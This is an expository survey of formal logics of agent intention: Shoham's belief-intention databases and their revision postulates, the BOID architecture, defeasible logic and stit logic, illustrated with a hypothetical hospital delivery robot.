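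Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that replan when something specific happens, such as the disappearance of the hole they are heading for. This resembles the filter override in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's architecture. A hospital robot of this type would ignore most changes but respond at once to a cancelled order, and so avoid most of the time a cautious robot spends reconsidering its plans. Rao and Georgeff's argument for commitment relies on the assumption that a system can recognise significant changes instantly. This is easy when the change is a message from the doctor, but much harder when the robot would have to deliberate to find out whether a change matters, as with a slightly longer queue at the lift.

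## Shoham and successors: intentions as a revisable database of plans

AgentSpeak and GOAL store plans or goals as data, but the programmer must decide much of what happens to that data when the robot learns something new. Yoav Shoham (2009), in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, made this the central problem. He proposed that a planner (any program that works out what to do) keep its results in two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. An intention is an action with a time attached, such as "collect the medicine at 11:00". The two databases must stay consistent whenever either changes, so that the planner can build on existing intentions when planning further actions.

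Shoham distinguishes psychological, social and artifactual perspectives on intention. The artifactual perspective is that of someone who builds a machine. According to van Zee, Dastani and colleagues in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions* (2015), he uses these perspectives as standards for judging a formal theory. By the artifactual standard, a theory of the databases succeeds if it helps a planner, even if it describes human minds badly.

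van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, show what a planner needs with a household robot called Bobby, which goes through three versions of its software. The first version puts each new order on top of a stack, so it abandons every task for the next one and finishes none. The second leaves each task until the last moment, and after a delay at an open bridge it reaches the grocery shop minutes after closing time. The third keeps a timetable but cannot rearrange it. It accepts three hours of cleaning at noon, misses the shopping it had planned for two o'clock and has nothing to cook at six. Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies specify when an agent may give up a goal, but none of them specifies when the agent will act on it.

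Shoham also applied the idea commercially in Timeful, an intelligent calendar application he developed with Jacob Banks and Dan Ariely. It raised more than $6.8 million, and Google bought it in 2015. Shoham says the 2009 paper contributed directly to the company's success. The theory suits a calendar unusually well because calendar entries are already actions with times, so the sale is at best weak evidence that the approach works for robots.

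### The quarrel with earlier logics

In a textbook, Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown call Cohen and Levesque's approach "the road to hell". Van Zee and colleagues, who report the remark, explain that the logic is so complicated that nobody investigated whether it has a complete set of axioms or whether a procedure can decide what follows in it. Later BDI logics did not adopt its chain of definitions. Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to drop a persistent goal for some further reason, but do not analyse what that reason might be.

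Defenders have a good answer to the first charge. In their course slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) agree that the original is formally complex, and rebuild its main ideas in a propositional logic with a sound and complete set of axioms. They also derive the persistence of goals instead of writing it into a definition. Their main assumption is that agents do not forget their choices, so the futures an agent prefers after an event are the continuations of those it preferred before. Suppose the robot has chosen futures in which it comes to believe the medicine has been delivered, and it then drives down a corridor, as it does in some of those futures. It still has the goal afterwards unless it now believes the goal has been achieved.

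The criticism was already out of date for Rao and Georgeff's logic, because they and Schild had supplied axioms and decision procedures. The older tradition can also express dates. Van Zee and colleagues show that their dated language, apart from its formulas about actions, translates into CTL*, where "at step 4" becomes four uses of the operator "next".

The remaining criticism is harder to answer. In Herzig and Lorini's logic, persistence holds only for events that occur in at least one preferred future. If the lift works in all of the robot's preferred futures but actually breaks down, none of those futures has a continuation, and the robot has to revise its goals. Herzig and Lorini identify this case but don't give the rules for revision that Shoham wanted.

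### Changing one's mind about facts

Belief revision already had a standard set of postulates, published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and known as AGM after their initials. In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon condensed them into six. They require the agent to believe the new information after revising, and if that information is compatible with its old beliefs, the agent just adds it to them. The result must be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself, and must not depend on how the information or the old beliefs are worded. The last two postulates together require that revising by "A and B" gives the same result as revising by A and then adding B, as long as B is compatible with the result of revising by A. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a method of revision satisfies all six exactly when it works as if the agent ranked possible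 situations by plausibility and moved to the most plausible ones in which the new information is true.

Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham extended this approach to intentions in 2010, with postulates for revising both databases and a theorem of the same kind. Their logic had two faults, identified in the 2015 paper. Its axioms were incomplete, and its test for whether intentions fit beliefs was too weak, because it required only one possible future in which the preconditions of all the intended actions hold. Suppose the hospital robot intends two errands in a row, each of which needs more than half its battery. In a future where it stays in its charging bay all morning, the battery is full at both starting times, so both preconditions hold. The robot's intentions therefore pass the test, although it cannot run both errands.

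### Preconditions as assumptions

The 2020 logic attaches a time to every statement. In the hospital robot example, moment 0 is 10:50 and each step lasts ten minutes, so 11:00 is moment 1 and 11:30 is moment 4. Then do(collect)₁ means that the robot collects the medicine at 11:00, pre(collect)₁ means that the precondition for collecting it holds at 11:00, and post(collect)₂ means that the result of collecting it holds at 11:10. □₀φ means that φ is true in every future still open at moment 0, and ◇₀φ means that φ is true in at least one. The futures form a tree, as in Rao and Georgeff's logic, but the agent performs exactly one action at each step and every action has a fixed outcome. The logic has a complete set of axioms. It is also decidable, because each formula has a latest moment and only finitely many relevant trees exist up to that moment, but its exact complexity is unknown.

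An action's result always follows it, and an action is possible if its precondition holds. The converse of the second rule is not an axiom, so the robot can plan to deliver at 11:30 without yet believing that it will be on the ward with the medicine by then, as long as it does not believe that it won't be. Shoham called this opportunistic planning, and it requires less of an agent than Bratman's means-end coherence does.

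To correct the fault in the 2010 test, van Zee and colleagues give each *sequence* of actions its own precondition. Suppose the robot intends to collect at 11:00 and deliver at 11:30. These intentions are coherent if the robot's beliefs do not rule out the following formula:

◇₀ ⋁ pre(collect, x, y, deliver)₁

The large "or" ranges over every pair of actions x and y that could fill the steps at 11:10 and 11:20. The robot therefore doesn't need to have chosen a route, as long as it doesn't believe that every route fails. Two errands that would together drain the battery no longer pass the check, because their joint precondition is false even if each errand is possible alone.

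### Beliefs that depend on the plan

The belief database contains only what van Zee and colleagues call strong beliefs, which concern the whole tree of futures and hold whatever the robot decides to do. "The lift works all morning" is one, and "it is possible to reach the ward by 11:30" is another. Weak beliefs are what follows once one adds the assumption that the robot carries out its intentions:

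weak beliefs = consequences of (strong beliefs + do(a)ₜ for each intended action a at time t)

The robot weakly believes that it will have the medicine at 11:10 and that the patient will have it at 11:40. The planner can use the first belief when arranging the delivery.

The separation prevents the Little Nell problem, which McDermott originally described as a fault in a database. Once Dudley's rescue plan is in the database, Nell counts as safe, so a consistency checker deletes the plan. The danger then returns, the program plans the rescue again, and the cycle repeats endlessly. If the program justifies plans by strong beliefs alone, this loop cannot start, because Nell's safety is only a weak belief. The same rule would also let Alex cancel his trip to buy beer if his friend's promise leads him to believe that there will be beer whatever he does.

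Preconditions are not necessary for actions in this logic, so the robot can, oddly, weakly believe that it will deliver without weakly believing that it will be on the ward. Van Zee and colleagues notice a similar puzzle, in which a traveller expects to be in Paris tomorrow but doesn't yet believe that there are train tickets. A designer can fix this for the robot by adding the strong belief that delivering happens only if its precondition holds, and the worked example below assumes this belief.

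### Revising both databases

A revision takes in a new strong belief, a new intention or both. The strong beliefs change first, by the six postulates above, and the intentions have no influence on that step. A robot therefore cannot conclude that the lift works because it needs the lift. The intentions change second, under five further postulates:

1. The resulting intentions are coherent with the revised beliefs.
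2. If the new intention is coherent on its own, the agent adopts it, even if every old intention has to go.
3. If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all.
4. The result contains nothing except old intentions and the new one.
5. The agent drops no more than it must: putting back any of the dropped intentions would make the result incoherent.

The third is redundant, since it follows from the fourth and fifth.

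The second postulate reverses Bratman's filter, under which existing intentions exclude conflicting options. If the laundry's request reaches the intention database, it displaces the existing intention about the medicine. Van Zee and colleagues follow AGM in assuming that something else has already decided whether to accept the new item. The planner must therefore apply the filter before it sends anything to the database, or the agent will behave like the first version of Bobby.

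The representation theorem in van Zee and Doder's *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) states that any operator satisfying these postulates can be represented by an ordering for the beliefs together with a selection function for the intentions. The ordering ranks trees of possible futures by plausibility, and the agent moves to the most plausible trees that fit the new information. The selection function then picks the intentions to keep. The theorem covers only plans up to a fixed horizon, because a single formula cannot in general describe beliefs about an endless future.

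The theorem is much more informative about beliefs than about intentions. For beliefs, it reduces the postulates to a simple account of ranking and choosing. For intentions, it mostly restates its assumptions, because the definition of a selection function contains five conditions that match the five postulates one for one. The theory also gives no reason to prefer one set of intentions over another when both are as large as coherence allows.

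### The broken lift

At 10:50 the robot is on the ground floor. It intends to collect the medicine from the ground-floor pharmacy at 11:00, deliver it upstairs at 11:30 and move some linen on the ground floor at noon. It then learns that the lift is broken and won't work until the afternoon. What it should do depends on the most plausible trees with a broken lift, and in particular on the ramp in those trees.

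| The ramp, in the most plausible trees | Intentions kept | Change in weak beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Takes twenty minutes | All three | The robot now believes that it will be on the ramp at 11:10 |
| Takes forty minutes | Collecting and linen | It no longer believes that the patient will have the medicine at 11:40 |
| Takes twenty minutes but leaves too little battery for the linen | Collecting, with either the delivery or the linen | It gives up believing in the result of whichever errand it drops |

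In all three cases the robot gives up the strong belief that the lift works. In the second case it cannot reach the ward by 11:30, so it drops the intention to deliver the medicine. It also drops the belief that the patient will have the medicine, because nothing else supported that belief. The robot still believes that it will be holding the medicine at 11:10. The fifth postulate requires it to keep the intention to collect the medicine, since collecting it is still possible.

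In the third case the postulates allow two results. To show that their theory has at least one working instance, van Zee and colleagues define an operator that goes through the old intentions in chronological order and keeps each one that still fits. It would keep the delivery at 11:30 and drop the linen at noon, which is right only because the more important errand happens to come first.

The robot's choice can also depend on whether it considers two pieces of news together or one at a time. Suppose that in the third case a nurse also asks the robot to wait by a bed upstairs at noon, which uses hardly any battery. If the robot deals with the lift first, it may keep the linen and drop the delivery. It then has to drop the linen too, because the nurse's request needs the noon slot, and it does neither errand. If it considers both pieces of news at once, it has to drop the linen anyway, so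 the fifth postulate makes it keep the delivery. van Zee and colleagues make the same point with a dentist's appointment, a meal and a film. A designer might reasonably conclude that a robot should collect incoming messages for a moment before it revises its plans.

### A second piece of bad news

The AGM postulates put few limits on a series of revisions. Suppose the robot learns that the lift is broken, believes that the ramp is open, and then learns that the ramp is closed. The postulates allow it to conclude that the lift works after all, because each revision may use an unrelated ranking. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed extra postulates in 1997 that connect one ranking with the next, and van Zee and colleagues adopt them.

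Their operator gives each situation a rank, and the agent believes what is true in all situations of rank 0. When news arrives, the operator lowers the ranks of all situations that fit the news by the same amount, so that the lowest reaches 0, and raises the ranks of all the others by one. The numbers in the first column below are invented for the hospital example.

| Situation | Rank at first | After "the lift is broken" | After "the ramp is closed" |
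|---|---|---|---|
| Lift works, ramp open | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lift works, ramp closed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lift broken, ramp open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lift broken, ramp closed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The robot now believes both pieces of news. The ranking allows it to recover earlier beliefs, but the intention database keeps no record of dropped intentions. If an engineer repairs the lift at 10:55, the robot can recover its belief that the ward is within reach, but by the fourth postulate the dropped delivery returns only if the planner submits it again.

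### An earlier theory that kept desires

In 2007, two years before Shoham's paper, Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge published *Towards a theory of intention revision*. Van Zee and colleagues describe its model as similar to Rao and Georgeff's, with separate representations of beliefs, desires and intentions and a special component for practical reasoning. The model revises intentions together with beliefs and already distinguishes beliefs that depend on the success of the agent's intentions. The main technical difference is that it defines revision mostly by operations on formulas and does not connect its rules to a ranking of situations.

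Grant, Kraus, Wooldridge and colleagues (2010) continued this line of work in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*. They state AGM-style postulates for revising beliefs, goals and intentions, compare strategies for reconsideration, and include a parsimony requirement that resembles the fifth postulate above. Their treatment is also syntactic. The database theory has a ranking and a theorem that these two accounts lack, but it leaves out desires and goals, which both accounts represent.

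### What the planner must still supply

van Zee and colleagues left goals out on purpose, to keep the analysis of revision manageable, and they acknowledge that goals are central to the problem. The hospital robot shows how much depends on them. If the doctor cancels the treatment, every action remains possible, so the databases stay coherent and the robot delivers medicine that nobody wants. If the ramp is closed all day, the robot still collects the medicine at 11:00, because the database has no record that it was collecting in order to deliver. Cohen and Levesque's extra condition for dropping a goal was vague, but it did at least provide a place for such reasons.

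Without goals, the database can only discard intentions, not replace them. When the ramp takes forty minutes, the robot could still deliver at 11:50, before the noon deadline. The fourth postulate stops the database from moving the delivery to that time, so the database on its own has the same fault as the third version of Bobby. The planner has to submit the new time as a fresh intention, which then displaces the linen intention. Shoham can fairly reply that this is the planner's job. But a theory meant to be judged by how well it serves a planner should identify which intentions have become pointless and which need a substitute, and this one identifies neither. Van Zee and colleagues see a drawback in adding goals, because the databases would then have to do part of the planning and deal with its old difficulties, such as working out which facts stay the same after an action.

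The theory captures only part of how plans become more detailed. The robot can leave the steps between 11:10 and 11:30 open, as Bratman's partial plans require, but the theory does not require it to fill them in. At 11:20 the robot can still be coherent without having chosen a route, as long as one remains possible, so the theory permits the delays of Bobby's second version. An intention is also a single action at a single moment, so the database cannot hold "deliver some time before noon" as an intention and later make it more exact. Steven Shapiro and others studied revision for complex hierarchical plans in 2012.

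Coherence is also a weak test because a plan passes it even if the robot thinks success is barely possible. Van Zee and colleagues suggest using a threshold instead, so that the robot would keep a set of intentions only if the probability that they are jointly achievable is high enough. They leave open whether a version of their theorem holds for such agents.

The 2020 paper's reviewers raised its most awkward case. Bobby can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both, and intends to buy food now. The planner adds an intention to buy the equipment two steps later. The two intentions are coherent because Bobby could rob a bank in between. If there is no other way to do both, Bobby weakly believes that it will rob the bank, though it never formed that intention. Similarly, if the only passable route to the patient runs through the isolation ward, the hospital robot comes to believe that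 it will enter the ward.

van Zee and colleagues suggest giving the agent the strong belief that there is no future in which it performs the forbidden action, or, since a later revision could remove that belief, taking the action off its list of abilities altogether. Either remedy keeps the robot out of the ward by misdescribing the hospital. The door is open and the robot is able to drive through it, but a rule forbids it to, and the database has no way to record a rule except as a fact about what is possible.

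## BOID: conflicts between obligations, intentions and desires

The ban on entering the isolation ward is an obligation, which is distinct from the robot's abilities, beliefs and desires. If the robot goes in, it breaks the obligation to stay out, but that obligation still holds, whereas a belief that it would stay out was false and should be given up. A desire is the robot's own, but the hospital can impose the ban on a robot that has no wish to stay out.

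Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) argue in *The BOID Architecture* that an agent's program should represent obligations explicitly, rather than simply making the agent obey every rule, because an autonomous agent may have a stronger desire or an earlier intention to do something else. Rules can also conflict with each other, and then the agent has to drop one. Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000) add in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* that rules go out of date, and that an agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different rules.

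### Obligations as a source of goals

Dignum and colleagues separate obligations from norms by how a group enforces them. Their example is an office where everybody starts work at nine. If this is a norm, people follow it because it makes planning meetings easier, and someone who always arrives at ten slowly loses standing. If it is an obligation, the employer has set a penalty, such as an hour's pay for anyone who is late more than three times. An agent that cared only about penalties would obey whenever the punishment, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeded what it would lose by obeying. Dignum and colleagues think agents usually have a further reason to obey, because a decent society also has a norm that people should meet their obligations.

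In this logic, O(p | q) is an obligation to make p true when q is true, with labels for who owes it to whom and who enforces it. It holds if, among the still-possible situations where q is true, those with p are better than those without p, and p is true in all the best ones. Each source of obligations has its own ranking of situations, based on its penalties.

When the flood leaves only the route through the isolation ward, the robot can deliver the medicine and enter the ward, or it can do neither. The doctor ranks the first outcome higher, and the infection-control team ranks the second higher. The robot therefore has an obligation to each of them, and this logic, unlike standard deontic logic, can describe the conflict without contradiction. If the same department had issued both orders, the two obligations would be inconsistent in this logic too.

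Obligations affect the agent's behaviour through the queue of events in its interpreter loop. When an obligation's condition q becomes true, the interpreter adds a "deontic event" to the queue, and the agent looks for a plan to respond to it. If the robot has to disinfect its wheels after entering the ward, entering creates the event, and a plan for disinfecting can then become an intention. But the agent may reject the plan because it conflicts with another obligation or with an existing intention. An unscrupulous agent could also plan to evade a burdensome obligation, for example by leaving the country. Dignum and colleagues reject a simpler design in which norms filter the agent's goals, because the agent would then obey whenever it could, without deciding to.

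This mechanism suits duties to do something better than it suits bans. The obvious plan for an obligation is to achieve whatever it requires, but if a robot banned from the ward is in the corridor, it has already achieved that goal, and the goal has no effect on the route it chooses ten minutes later. The designer has to write a plan that keeps checking whether the robot is obeying the ban, or let the agent weigh the ban against its other reasons before it adopts a goal.

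*From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) describes how an agent weighs its desires, obligations and norms in a single decision that produces its goals. In the paper's example, a software agent looking for a book for its user commits itself, through bad timing, to buying three copies. The user needs one and can spend $50 in total.

| Seller | Price | If the agent does not pay | Reason to pay this seller |
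|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | A $10 cancellation fee, which Amazon may waive | It avoids the only penalty in money |
| eBay | $35 | Damage to the user's public reputation | A norm gives public commitments priority |
| El Cheapo, a book broker | $28 | Some hassle, and a loss of reputation with the broker only | The user wants to spend as little as possible |

Even with the cancellation fee, buying through the broker costs only $38. Dignum and colleagues propose settling such conflicts with preference orderings, but they solve only simple special cases. The best choice can also depend on the future, since a user who will never return to eBay has less reason to protect a reputation there.

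### Four sets of rules

In BOID, which stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, obligations compete directly with the agent's own attitudes. Each of the four components is a set of default rules. The rule a ↪ w means that an agent that has accepted a should also accept w, unless it has already accepted ¬w. The intention component holds intentions from earlier decisions. The agent also receives observations, which no rule can override.

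Every rule has a number. The agent starts with its observations and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the rules whose conditions it has accepted and whose conclusions are new and do not contradict anything accepted so far.
2. It applies the rule with the lowest number, and accepts the conclusion along with everything that follows from it logically.
3. It returns to the first step, and stops when no rule is left to apply.

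The final set of conclusions is called an extension. If the observations are consistent, so is the extension, because the agent never accepts a formula once it has accepted its negation. (The published definition omits the requirement that a conclusion be new, so taken literally it would make the agent apply its first rule forever, but the surrounding explanation includes the requirement.) A planner then works out which actions would make the extension true. After acting, the agent updates its four components and starts again with fresh observations.

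In most versions, belief rules have the lowest numbers, so each time the agent accepts an obligation, an intention or a desire, it uses its belief rules to work out the consequences before accepting anything else. Broersen and colleagues took the idea of ranked default rules from Thomason's 2000 logic of beliefs and desires, and added obligations and earlier intentions.

"The BOID Architecture" lists fifteen kinds of conflict, four within a single component and eleven between components. For example, an obligation to be honest can conflict with an obligation to be polite, and an obligation to visit one's mother-in-law this weekend can conflict with an intention to attend a conference.

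### Agent types as orderings

The simplest way to number the rules is to rank whole components, and Broersen and colleagues name each ranking by the order of the components' initials. Beliefs come first in six of the 24 possible orders, and agents with these orders are called *realistic*. An agent that put desires before beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. If it wanted a long holiday, it would conclude that it was going to have one, even though it believed it could not get the time off work.

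*Simple-minded* (or stable) agents are realistic agents that put intentions before both obligations and desires. *Social* agents put obligations before desires, and *selfish* agents put desires before obligations.

| Order | Simple-minded? | Social or selfish? | Which comes first, obligation or intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Yes | Social | Intention |
| BIDO | Yes | Selfish | Intention |
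| BOID | No | Social | Obligation |
| BODI | No | Social | Obligation |
| BDIO | No | Selfish | Intention |
| BDOI | No | Selfish | Obligation |

A social agent therefore won't necessarily interrupt what it is doing to meet an obligation. A BIOD agent that intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit its mother will go to the cinema, unless something makes it reconsider.

### The robot at the ward door

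After the flood, the only route that gets the medicine to the patient by noon crosses the isolation ward. The robot has six rules:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B1: deliver ↪ enter | Delivering by noon means entering the ward |
| B2: ¬enter ↪ ¬deliver | Staying out of the ward means missing noon |
| I1: true ↪ deliver | The robot has already decided to deliver by noon |
| O1: true ↪ ¬enter | The robot must stay out of the ward |
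| O2: enter ↪ disinfect | If it enters, it must disinfect its wheels |
| O3: ¬deliver ↪ tell | If it is not going to deliver by noon, it must tell the nurse |

At the start the robot has accepted neither "deliver" nor "¬enter", so no belief rule applies. What happens next depends on the order.

| Step | Obligations above intentions | Intentions above obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O1 adds ¬enter | I1 adds deliver |
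| 2 | B2 adds ¬deliver | B1 adds enter |
| 3 | O3 adds tell | O2 adds disinfect |
| 4 | ¬deliver blocks I1 | enter blocks O1 |
| Extension | ¬enter, ¬deliver, tell | deliver, enter, disinfect |

A robot that puts obligations first stays out of the ward, gives up on the noon deadline and tells the nurse. A robot that puts intentions first breaks the rule by crossing the ward, then disinfects its wheels. The second robot still responds to obligations, including the obligation to disinfect its wheels, which arises only because it broke the rule.

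Suppose the robot also *desires* to deliver by noon, which adds the rule D1: true ↪ deliver. A BDOI robot applies D1 before it reaches the ban, so it enters, even though it ranks obligations above intentions. Of the six realistic types, only BOID and BODI now stay out. The BDOI robot counts as selfish even though it enters for the patient's sake, because the label depends only on where desires come in the order.

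The designer has to write the link between delivering and entering in both directions, because a default rule does not imply its contrapositive. Without B2, a robot that puts obligations first would accept ¬enter and then deliver, and ¬enter would block B1. The planner would then receive the task of delivering by noon without entering the ward, which is impossible.

A similar gap appears in an example from Broersen and colleagues. An agent intends to go to a conference, and its secretary has booked an expensive flight. The agent is obliged not to spend too much but desires a better hotel. The paper reports that a BIOD agent takes the cheap hotel and a BIDO agent the better one. By the paper's definition, however, the BIDO agent should also conclude that it is not spending too much, because it has no rule for inferring that the flight and the hotel together cost too much.

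The rule deliver ↪ wake would put "wake" in the extension of a robot that delivers. Broersen and colleagues do not want an expected side effect to become a desire, but the extension is a single set of formulas, with no labels to separate what the agent wants from what it only expects. If the robot copied the whole set into its intention component for the next round, it would intend to wake the patients. The update therefore has to track which component each conclusion came from.

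### Comparing whole outcomes

With a complete order, the agent settles each conflict as soon as it reaches it, before it has worked out what else follows. Dignum and colleagues gave an example in 2000 where this goes wrong. Al has an obligation to do a task for Bob, and a norm requires him to tell Bob if he does not intend to do it. The duty to tell Bob arises only once Al decides against the task, but it should still affect his decision, because the task may be trivial while failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable.

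Broersen and colleagues therefore describe a fuller version of BOID in which several rules may share a number. The agent calculates a separate extension for each way of breaking the ties, and another component selects one. A robot that ranks obligations and intentions equally obtains both extensions from the ward example and can compare them. If disinfecting its wheels takes two hours and would delay medicine for four other patients, the robot has a reason to stay out that it could not have found by comparing I1 with O1 alone.

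The problem is then how to select an extension. Broersen and colleagues suggest six methods, including choosing at random, choosing the largest or smallest, and choosing the one that has most in common with the others. They concede that all six have drawbacks and leave the matter for further research.

### A faster logic for the same agents

*BIO Logical Agents* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2007) describes BOID's agent types in defeasible logic, which has three kinds of rule. A *strict* rule has no exceptions, as in "anything in the isolation ward is in the hospital". A *defeasible* rule supports its conclusion unless a conflicting rule prevents it, as in "normally, robots must stay out of the isolation ward". A *defeater* can block a conclusion but cannot support one. For example, "if the ward has no patients, the ban may not apply" could stop the robot from concluding that it must stay out,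 without giving it any reason to go in. A separate list records which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

To establish a conclusion p defeasibly, the agent first checks that its strict rules do not establish ¬p. It then needs a strict or defeasible rule for p whose conditions it has established. Finally, for every rule against p, including defeaters, it must either show that one of the rule's conditions fails or have a stronger applicable rule for p.

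Suppose the ward is empty. If the hospital has ranked the ban above the exception, the robot concludes that it must stay out. If the hospital has not ranked them, the robot draws no conclusion about the ban. Now suppose a second defeasible rule requires the robot to enter in an emergency, and there is an emergency. If neither rule is stronger, the robot concludes neither that it must enter nor that it must stay out. A BOID agent with tied rules would instead produce one extension for each rule and choose between the extensions.

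Defeasible logic is attractive because it is fast. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* proves that the time needed to work out the conclusions grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. BOID allows arbitrary propositional formulas, so at each step the agent has to check whether a formula follows from everything it has accepted, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Defeasible logic is faster partly because its language is simpler and its conclusions are single facts or their negations. BOID's prototype, written in Prolog, gets a similar benefit by storing extensions as lists of such facts.

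Obligations can reduce this saving. Governatori and Rotolo call an agent social if its obligations prevail over its *intentions*, so a BIOD agent would not be social. They show that a social agent in this sense either needs more complex computations or has philosophical drawbacks.

Suppose the hospital allows the robot an hour a day in the public corridors, and the robot intends to run eight errands of different lengths and importance. Each errand fits within the hour, but all eight together exceed it. Finding the most valuable set of errands that the robot can keep can take extra computation, because it may have to compare up to 256 combinations. A robot that drops errands in a fixed order decides faster, but it may give up an important one needlessly.

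### Who sets the order

In BOID, the designer fixes the order before the agent starts running. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, classify agents by how they resolve conflicts. A hospital could use the architecture to see what each type of robot would do at the ward door, but would find no reason in it to buy one type over another. *Rationale behind the concept of goal* makes a related criticism of BOID and of Governatori and Rotolo's system. It credits both with settling conflicts between beliefs and intentions in their structure, but objects that they use mental attitudes and obligations only to define which kinds of agent are admissible.

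*Programming BOID-plan agents deliberating about conflicts among defeasible mental attitudes and plans* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2004) presents a language in which the programmer also writes the agent's process of deliberation. This gives the programmer more control over how the agent generates and selects its goals. The language leaves open whether the manufacturer, the ward manager or somebody else should decide what the program does.

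A single order of components is also too crude for a hospital. Suppose another rule forbids the robot from crossing the lobby while the floor is wet. Most people would want an urgent delivery to take priority over the lobby rule but not over the isolation rule. A BOID robot obeys both rules and misses the delivery, while a BIOD robot breaks both to make it.

Defenders of BOID can reasonably reply that each rule has its own number, so the designer can give the isolation ban 1, the delivery 2 and the lobby rule 3, with belief rules before all of them. The basic calculation allows this. Only the definition of an agent type requires all the rules in one component to come before or after all those in another. Designers of verified agents do something similar when they rank ethical principles. The drawback is that labels such as "social" no longer describe the robot, and its designer has much more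 to decide, since twenty rules form 190 pairs and the order might matter in any of them.

Conditions in the rules add further flexibility. If the hospital wants the robot to cross the ward with adrenaline but not with painkillers, the designer can add the obligation "emergency ↪ deliver" and rank it above the ban. This works for exceptions that somebody has foreseen.

Ranking rules individually does not help when several weak reasons together should outweigh a strong one. The rule with the lowest number applies first, however many other rules it then blocks. If a ban at number 1 blocks forty deliveries at numbers 2 to 41, the robot makes none of them. The agent in the book-buying case also had to consider the size of each penalty, which a ranking does not record. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching gains and losses to the rules as a possible extension, but that would bring back much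 of the calculation of expected utility that Bratman introduced intentions to avoid.

Later work leaves more of these decisions to the agent. *BOID** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) adds a component for deliberating about goals, so that the agent can anticipate future situations. It uses abduction, which means reasoning from a result back to a possible explanation. In the original architecture, the agent reasons only forwards from its current observations.

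*Towards Forward Responsibility in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) lets priorities change while the system is running. A forward responsibility can guide an agent's future decisions, as opposed to blame for something it has already done. Each responsibility has a level in a hierarchy, which the agent uses to select among its intentions. Agents that share a responsibility can raise its priority when too few of them are working on it and lower it when too many are.

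Suppose two robots share responsibility for supplying a ward, and one breaks down. The other can raise the task's priority and commit to it without a change to its program, whereas in BOID somebody would have to renumber the rules. But a task that is short of robots is not necessarily urgent, and raising the priority of supplies could put them above the isolation rule unless the designer keeps that rule at a level supplies cannot reach. The robots also need a way to break ties, because two idle robots that notice a shortage at the same moment may both take on the task, notice a surplus and both withdraw, much like Thomason's two rescuers.

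## Stit logic: doing something knowingly, intentionally and against an obligation

Suppose the hospital robot has made its delivery, and patients along the way complain that it woke them. BOID determines what an agent should do next, but the complaint is about something the robot has already done. To judge the complaint, the hospital has to find out whether the robot woke the patients, whether it knew it was doing so, whether it meant to, and whether it had a duty to let them sleep. Stit logic can express all four conditions. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that", and the logic goes back to a 1988 paper by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff.

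### Choices and histories

A stit model is a tree of moments. A history is one complete path through the tree, so many histories can pass through a single moment. The choices available to an agent at a moment divide the histories through it into groups, with each history in exactly one group. Making a choice limits the actual history to one of these groups, which usually contains several histories.

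At ten o'clock the robot can take the corridor past the bedrooms, take a quiet service passage or stay in its charging bay. At the same moment, a nurse chooses whether to wait at the ward door, where somebody has to take the medicine from the robot. Six histories pass through this moment:

| Robot's choice | Nurse waits at the door | Nurse stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | h1: medicine arrives, patients wake | h2: no delivery, patients wake |
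| Service passage | h3: medicine arrives, patients sleep | h4: no delivery, patients sleep |
| Charging bay | h5: no delivery, patients sleep | h6: no delivery, patients sleep |

Each row is one of the robot's choices, and each column is one of the nurse's. Stit logic requires every combination of simultaneous choices to be possible, so no cell may be empty. This condition, called the independence of agents, is awkward when two robots are in front of a lift that holds only one. They cannot both enter, so each robot's choice has to be modelled as *trying* to enter.

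Formulas are true or false at a moment on a particular history. The formula [r]φ, "the robot sees to it that φ", is true on a history if φ is true on every history in the group the robot chooses there. On h1 the robot takes the corridor, which leaves h1 and h2 possible, and the patients wake on both, so [r]wake is true. The medicine arrives on h1 but not on h2, so the robot does not see to it that the medicine arrives. The nurse doesn't either, because nothing arrives on h5, but the two of them bring about the delivery together.

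Expressing ability requires a second operator. □φ means that φ is true on every history through the moment, and so is already settled, while ◇φ means that φ is true on at least one. The formula ◇[r]sleep therefore means that the robot has a choice that would guarantee the patients' sleep. It is true on all six histories, including h1, where the robot wakes them, whereas [r]sleep is true only on h3 to h6. Expressing a complaint about the robot's conduct requires both formulas, and KARO has no counterpart to [r]sleep.

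### Knowing what one is doing

Knowledge here concerns pairs of a moment and a history, because an agent can be unsure about its own action as well as its surroundings. K[r]φ means that the robot knowingly sees to it that φ. If the robot knows which route it is taking but not what the nurse is doing, it cannot tell h1 from h2. The patients wake on both histories, so on h1 the robot knowingly wakes them.

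Now suppose a faulty sensor leaves the robot unable to distinguish taking the corridor with a loud motor from taking it with a silent one. If the motor is loud, [r]wake is true but K[r]wake is false, so the robot wakes the patients unknowingly.

The order of K and ◇ matters. In the earlier case of the medicine cupboard with two possible codes, the robot knows that one of its choices would open the door, so K◇[r]open is true. But it cannot enter either code knowing that the door will open, so ◇K[r]open is false.

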